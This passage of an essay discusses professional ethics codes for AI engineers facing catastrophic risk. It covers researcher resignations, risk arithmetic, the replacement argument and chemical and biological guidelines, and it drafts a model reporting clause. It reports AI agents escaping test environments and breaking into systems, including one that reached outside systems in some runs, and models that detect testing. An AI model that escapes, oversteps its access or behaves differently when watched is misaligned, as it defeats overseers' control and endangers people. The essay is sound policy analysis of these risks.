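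None of these designs would test whether a promise works better when colleagues have made it too. Testing that would require assigning whole teams to sign or not to sign, and because teammates tend to behave alike, the study would need more participants than if engineers were assigned individually. With teams of eight and a modest correlation of 0.1 between teammates, detecting a ten-point effect would require about 166 teams, or more than 1,300 engineers. Several companies would probably have to take part, with a university holding the answers so that managers could not find out what each engineer had refused to approve.

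The researchers should repeat the review six months later without asking anyone to sign again. If the effect has gone by then, an oath at graduation is probably not worthwhile, and a company would do better to put the promise on the release form.

A company could go further and copy the Dutch audit. Staff would agree in advance that a real release review might contain a planted fault at some point during the year. The security team would keep a list of these faults and remove each one before the product reached customers. This would test what engineers do in their ordinary work, when they have a deadline and a manager is waiting for an answer. Before the first review begins, the company should commit to publishing the result, because otherwise outsiders are likely to hear only about the promises that worked.

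## Extending a code to catastrophic risk

A company can plant a fault to see whether its engineers report an agent that escapes from a test, but it cannot rehearse a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of harm on the scale of mass deaths, up to human extinction. Yet some of the people who build the most capable models believe their work carries such a risk.

### What Coxon and Hubinger said

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation on X. He wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according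 to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

In Mills (2026), *Scoop*, Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but that a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI behave as people intend), replied that Coxon was right. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quotes him as saying "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Hubinger personally put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was "not clearly on track" to have one. He later clarified that he considers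 today's models low risk, according to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*.

The 10% is one expert's judgement rather than a test result, though not an unusual one. Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was about losing control of advanced AI. Others reject the whole idea, including Ball, who in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* calls it a story imposed by the AI industry. Fortune notes that sceptics see such warnings as a way to make products seem all-powerful. That suspicion does not fit Coxon well, since he gave up his Anthropic shares before he spoke.

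### Whether the existing clauses cover it

Most existing duties to report would cover a small chance of an enormous harm. The IEEE code, the ACM code and the Software Engineering Code all require the people they cover to report even possible dangers, and none sets a minimum probability.

The NSPE's rule is harder to apply when people disagree about how likely the harm is. An engineer can reasonably believe in a danger that her colleagues doubt, as long as she has reasons and is honest about her uncertainty. But the rule applies only when someone overrules her in circumstances that "endanger life or property", and a manager who thinks the danger is imaginary will deny that those circumstances exist.

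Reporting also achieves little here. These clauses are meant for a danger that an employer ignores or the public hasn't heard of. Hubinger told the public himself, and his employer already knew. He has arguably done what the IEEE asks of its members, and the work continues. An engineer who agrees with him still has to decide whether she may go on doing it, and only the paramountcy clause bears directly on that decision.

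### What 10% means against a safety limit

A 10% chance spread evenly over ten years is about 1% a year. Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), has a limit for risks that an activity imposes on members of the public in the wider interest of society. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* sets this limit at a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year, so Hubinger's figure is about 100 times the limit. HSE also has a limit for accidents at a single industrial site that kill 50 people or more.

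| Limit | Highest tolerable chance per year | How far 1% a year exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| Death of a given member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | 100 times |
| Accident at one site that kills 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 50 times |
| The same limit, extended to an accident that kills everyone | About 1 in 800 billion | 8 billion times |

The last row extends HSE's limit in the simplest way, by requiring an accident that kills ten times as many people to be ten times rarer. HSE did not calculate this row. By the same rule, a 1% chance a year would be just tolerable for an accident that killed one person.

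Nobody should adopt 1 in 800 billion as a target, because nobody could show that a company had met it. HSE based its accident limit on the risk from the chemical plants at Canvey Island on the Thames, which ministers judged only just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that this limit may not suit very different kinds of risk, but 1% a year is far above both of its limits. When a risk at a major hazard site is intolerable, HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* requires action to reduce it "almost irrespective of cost".

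If "paramount" means absolute priority, or a minimum level of safety that no commercial reason can override, the paramountcy clause would forbid the work. Even if it means only that safety carries heavy weight, the work isn't clearly permitted. A 10% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths, more than the roughly 600 million people who would otherwise die of all causes in a decade. Even an AI that ended all death tomorrow would need more than ten years to save enough lives to offset that risk. It would keep saving lives afterwards, but delaying the technology a few years to make it safer would preserve most of that benefit.

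One weakness of the literal reading is that the risk probably isn't spread evenly across models. Hubinger considers today's models low risk, so he must expect most of the danger to come from later ones. An engineer who tests this year's model for hospitals may be well within the limit, while one who trains a much more capable successor may be far over it. The clause would then forbid some of the work at a company and allow the rest.

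Hubinger's 10% estimate could also be wrong. Suppose an engineer thinks there is only a 1% chance that it is correct, and that otherwise there is no risk. Her estimate is then 0.1% over the decade, or 1 in 10,000 a year, which is HSE's limit. To get below that limit, she has to be more than 99% sure that Hubinger is wrong, and few people can honestly claim that about such a new technology. But the same arithmetic would let anyone stop a project by giving a high enough estimate, which is a good reason not to build a code around such estimates.

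Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has a way of deciding that doesn't depend on risk estimates. It starts by expecting firms to follow established good practice, and it considers a ban when it can't find controls "that one could feel confident would work in practice". Such cases are rare. Britain banned 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen, in 1967 because exposure to it was so difficult to control. HSE will also consider a ban when experts think the controls are adequate but society, through its democratic processes, does not.

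For someone drafting a code, the most useful part of Hubinger's statement is the admission that there is no plan yet. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, said something similar in a personal capacity. Nolan reports Marks's view that nobody can yet reliably align such models, though researchers have "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Engineers who disagree strongly about the odds of extinction could still agree on whether anyone has shown that a particular control works.

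### The replacement argument

Many people who share Hubinger's fears work at AI companies because they expect someone less careful to do the work otherwise. Joe Carlsmith explained his version of this reasoning in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), when he left the charitable funder to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude. He gives a double-digit probability that AI destroys humanity's future, and accepts that Anthropic itself might cause this. He doesn't think the medical and economic benefits justify the risk. In his view, the only viable justifications for trying to build superintelligence rest on the possibility that someone else will build it anyway.

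A hypothetical example shows why the argument is attractive. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of containing a catastrophic fault. A careful tester has a 60% chance of finding the fault if it exists, and the person who would replace her has a 40% chance. The risk of an undetected fault is 4% if she stays and 6% if she leaves, so she should stay. But suppose that if every qualified tester refused, the company would have to wait for outside reviewers with a 90% chance of finding the fault. The risk would then be 1%. Each tester is right that leaving on her own would raise the risk, but because they all stay, it remains at 4% instead of falling to 1%.

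An employer can replace an engineer who refuses a project with one who will do it. Luegenbiehl and Davis wanted codes to solve this problem by letting engineers count on one another to refuse. This works only where the code binds the potential replacements, so it doesn't stop a rival company or country whose engineers never accepted it.

The value of the answer depends on those rivals. Carlsmith thinks some of them would push ahead whatever anyone else did, so a company can't assume that others would match its restraint. Coxon told Mills that there was perhaps "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which can help to justify pushing ahead. Both may be right, about different competitors. An engineer at one company is badly placed to find out, and she mostly hears about the others from colleagues who are trying to beat them.

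The argument also omits what people can achieve by resigning. A replacement could take over Coxon's work but couldn't undo the publicity from his resignation. Within a day or so, Senator Bernie Sanders had endorsed his concerns and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Those who stay can make a reckless company look more trustworthy than it is, a drawback Carlsmith acknowledges. But Hubinger and Marks spoke just as bluntly without resigning, and their jobs made them harder to dismiss.

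A reader of Carlsmith's post objected that someone who judges whether a model is safe shouldn't stand to lose a fortune if they decide it isn't. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real, but decided to take the shares for now, partly to give money away and partly for his own security, and to keep the decision under review. IEEE members must avoid or disclose conflicts of interest, and it would be reasonable to apply that rule to shares held by anyone who approves releases.

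In the blog post *Good people refuse to do bad things*, software engineer Antonin (2026) treats "someone worse would replace me" as an excuse. He challenges engineers who claim to be changing a company from within to show what they have changed. This seems a fair test, and an engineer could apply it to herself by keeping a private list of the releases she delayed and the faults she found, then asking after a year whether a replacement would have done less.

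She could also decide in advance what would make her leave, as Rotblat left the atomic bomb project once he learned that Germany had abandoned its own. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, gave his own conditions in an interview quoted beneath Carlsmith's post. He would want no part in an AI that could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, his decision would depend on whether stopping would persuade governments and other companies to act, or they would laugh and carry on.

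No code that covers AI engineers makes an exception for work that someone else would do less carefully. The closest is the ACM's allowance for ethically justified harm. Clause 1.03 of the Software Engineering Code is stricter. It lets an engineer approve software only if she has good reason to believe it is safe, and what a competitor might release has no bearing on that. But these codes don't generally require her to resign. The argument that someone less careful would replace her can therefore justify staying in the job, but not approving a model she believes is unsafe or keeping quiet about it.

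### Why such a risk is hard to put in a code

Engineers have no agreed practice for building a system that may be more capable than they are, and companies are still working out why the systems they already have misbehave. Hall reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that in July Anthropic described three break-ins by its models as more a failure of operations than of alignment. In September, after finding a fourth, it put more emphasis on the models' biased reasoning and recklessness. Testing is also becoming less reliable. Coxon told Mills that models now detect when someone is testing them and reason about it, so good behaviour in a test may not continue after release.

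Responsibility for catastrophic risk can be spread across so many engineers that each one's share seems negligible. If 10,000 engineers contribute equally to a 10% chance of extinction over a decade, each one's share is 1 in 100,000, or one in a million a year. Yet with 8 billion people at risk, each engineer's ten-year share amounts to 80,000 expected deaths. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) avoids this problem by assessing all the chemical plant that one company controls at a site as a single activity, rather than dividing the risk by the number of people who work there. An AI code should likewise judge a training project as a whole, although that doesn't settle what someone who wrote one small part of it should do.

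Most of the evidence is secret. According to Nolan, OpenAI began training a model much more powerful than its best public one on 28 August and told reporters 11 days later. Anthropic allowed Carlsmith to write freely about AI as long as he made clear that he spoke only for himself, but he needs its approval for anything specifically about his work there. That is more freedom than many employers give, but the company still controls what outsiders would most need to know.

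Many engineers want to slow down but don't want to do it alone. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter asking for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has said he favours both voluntary steps and binding rules for every company. A code that slowed only the people who adopted it would give everyone else an advantage.

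Engineers have usually improved their codes and standards after something went wrong. Extinction would leave nobody to improve them, and Carlsmith points out that researchers can't learn to control superintelligence by repeatedly failing at it. They can learn from near misses, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, but only if someone notices them and tells people at other companies.

### What chemists and biologists wrote

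Chemistry and biology have guidelines for work that could kill very large numbers of people. Chemists from more than twenty countries drew up the Hague Ethical Guidelines in 2015 with support from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. In 2021, Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the InterAcademy Partnership, a worldwide network of science academies, produced the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines.

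| | Hague Ethical Guidelines | Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty behind them | Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, with inspectors | Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, without inspectors |
| What they ask of scientists | Benefit people and the environment, teach others about misuse, protect chemicals and equipment from theft, report misuse to the relevant authorities | Obey the law, manage risks throughout a project, take care over what they publish, train others, cooperate across borders |
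| Whom else they address | People who supervise chemists | Institutions that employ or fund scientists |
| Uptake | Basis for the Global Chemists' Code of Ethics of 2016 | Backed by the InterAcademy Partnership; members of the treaty discussed them in 2022 but did not adopt them |

Both documents are templates that universities and societies can adapt into their own codes, so neither binds anyone by itself. The chemists turned theirs into an international code within about a year, which suggests that a short template can spread quickly. But it is much easier to count endorsements than to find evidence that either document has stopped a scientist from doing something dangerous.

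They also had a much easier job than an AI code would, because the treaties had already prohibited the worst projects, and AI engineers have no comparable treaty. No chemist has to work out whether a new nerve gas would do more good than harm. Nearly every country has joined the chemical weapons treaty, which weakens the argument that a rival will make the weapon anyway. Members must also name a national authority for the treaty, so a chemist who discovers misuse has an obvious place to start.

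The guidelines are mainly about misuse, such as theft or a secret weapons programme. Hubinger fears an AI that its makers intended to be helpful. The Tianjin text is more relevant to this fear because scientists have to look for risks throughout a project, not just secure the laboratory. But neither document gives scientists an explicit right to refuse work, which an AI code would need.

### A model clause

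A professional society could add something like this to its code:

> This clause applies if I have evidence that an AI system has escaped a test environment, resisted shutdown or hidden its actions; that it gives people help they could not easily get elsewhere towards killing thousands; or that my company plans to train or release a more capable system without stating which controls it relies on and what result would show they had failed. I will report the evidence in writing to my company's safety board within three days. If the board does not act within 14 days, or people are in immediate danger, I will report it to the government office that the society lists for my country. I may refuse to work on the system until reviewers from outside the company have examined the evidence, and I do not have to prove that a catastrophe is likely. Until the review is finished, I will not take over work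 that a colleague has refused under this clause. What a competitor might do is not a reason to stay silent or to approve a system.

No part of it depends on the 10% figure, because an engineer would have to report an escape whether they thought the chance of extinction was one in a million or one in three.

Item 2 of the draft gives an engineer three days to report, which is too long in the invented case of the agent that reached outside systems in 3 of 200 runs. The manager wanted to release the agent in two days, so the report could come after the release. Item 2 should read "within three days, and before any release". With that change, the clause works fairly well. The engineer reports the three runs and declines to approve the release, and no colleague who has accepted the code will approve it in her place.

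The Hugging Face break-in is a harder test, because the part of item 1 about escapes would have applied only after OpenAI's staff found out. The part about stating controls might have helped earlier, if it had made the company specify the signs of a failing test environment and someone had watched for them.

Hubinger could keep his job under the clause. If Anthropic planned a much more capable model without stating its controls, he would have to report this and could refuse to help. "Must refuse" would require engineers to agree on which systems are too dangerous, and they don't. "May refuse" does leave him open to pressure from a manager who points out that he doesn't have to refuse, and some people will think it too weak for someone who believes the work could kill everyone.

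The clause gets around the lack of agreed practice by making each company set its own standard, which could be weak. Outside reviewers could criticise the standard, but the clause doesn't let them reject it, and the draft doesn't specify who chooses the reviewers or how long they have. The society should choose them and give them a deadline, perhaps 30 days. Otherwise one trivial escape could stall a project for a year, and companies would stop hiring people who had accepted the code.

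The duty to report depends on what an engineer has seen, so having a small share of the project doesn't excuse her. But she may see only a fragment that looks harmless, so the safety board has to put the reports together. Sending evidence to a government office avoids publishing secrets, although existing whistleblower laws would protect only some of these reports. Engineers can learn from near misses before a disaster if the reviewers publish what they find, but this doesn't help if the first serious failure comes without warning.

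The clause handles rivalry worse than any other difficulty. Item 4 protects an engineer from colleagues who have accepted the code, but her company can give the work to someone who hasn't, or move it to another country. Chemists could leave this problem largely to a treaty. Item 4 also carries some antitrust risk when members at competing companies decline the same work, which is another reason to keep the review short.

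### Help or distraction

Sharma thinks professional norms can do things that laws can't. She told Gosier that when the stakes are this high and outsiders need so much expertise even to evaluate the work, those who do it have "a huge responsibility to exercise self-restraint". A professional culture would help by giving engineers "loyalty to something outside of your employer or yourself". Sharma argues in her article that even at its best, the government lacks the speed and expertise to solve the problem on its own. September's events give her some support, since the public learned from Anthropic's researchers themselves how worried they were.

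Others don't want to leave the decision to the industry. Stanciuc reports that Coxon doesn't think private companies should decide alone whether to develop such systems, and a code for their employees would leave most of that decision with them. Carlsmith wants coordination and enforcement to ensure that nobody builds superintelligence until people understand much better how to do it safely. He is also wary of any plan that relies on Anthropic doing the right thing even if it severely damaged its business. If the company's own staff doubt that it would, outsiders have little reason to think a code would be more reliable.

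Voluntary promises could give politicians an excuse not to act. Gosier mentions that AI company leaders recently signed a self-policing agreement with the White House, even as many people were calling for a stronger government role. A professional code could easily become another agreement of that kind.

Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, told Hall that the incidents so far have generally been security incidents. If the immediate danger is agents accessing systems they shouldn't, he thinks better security may be the more attainable place to start. He could still support most of the model clause, because an escaped agent is worth reporting whether it is an ordinary security lapse or an early sign of something worse. Ball would probably object to any clause that mentions catastrophe as repeating the industry's own story, but supporting the draft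 doesn't require believing that AI threatens human extinction.

The objection that codes are a distraction is strongest against a code that keeps every complaint inside a company or professional society. The model clause sends unresolved evidence to a government office that might otherwise never see it. That office would also need the legal power to halt a training run, which no professional society can grant.
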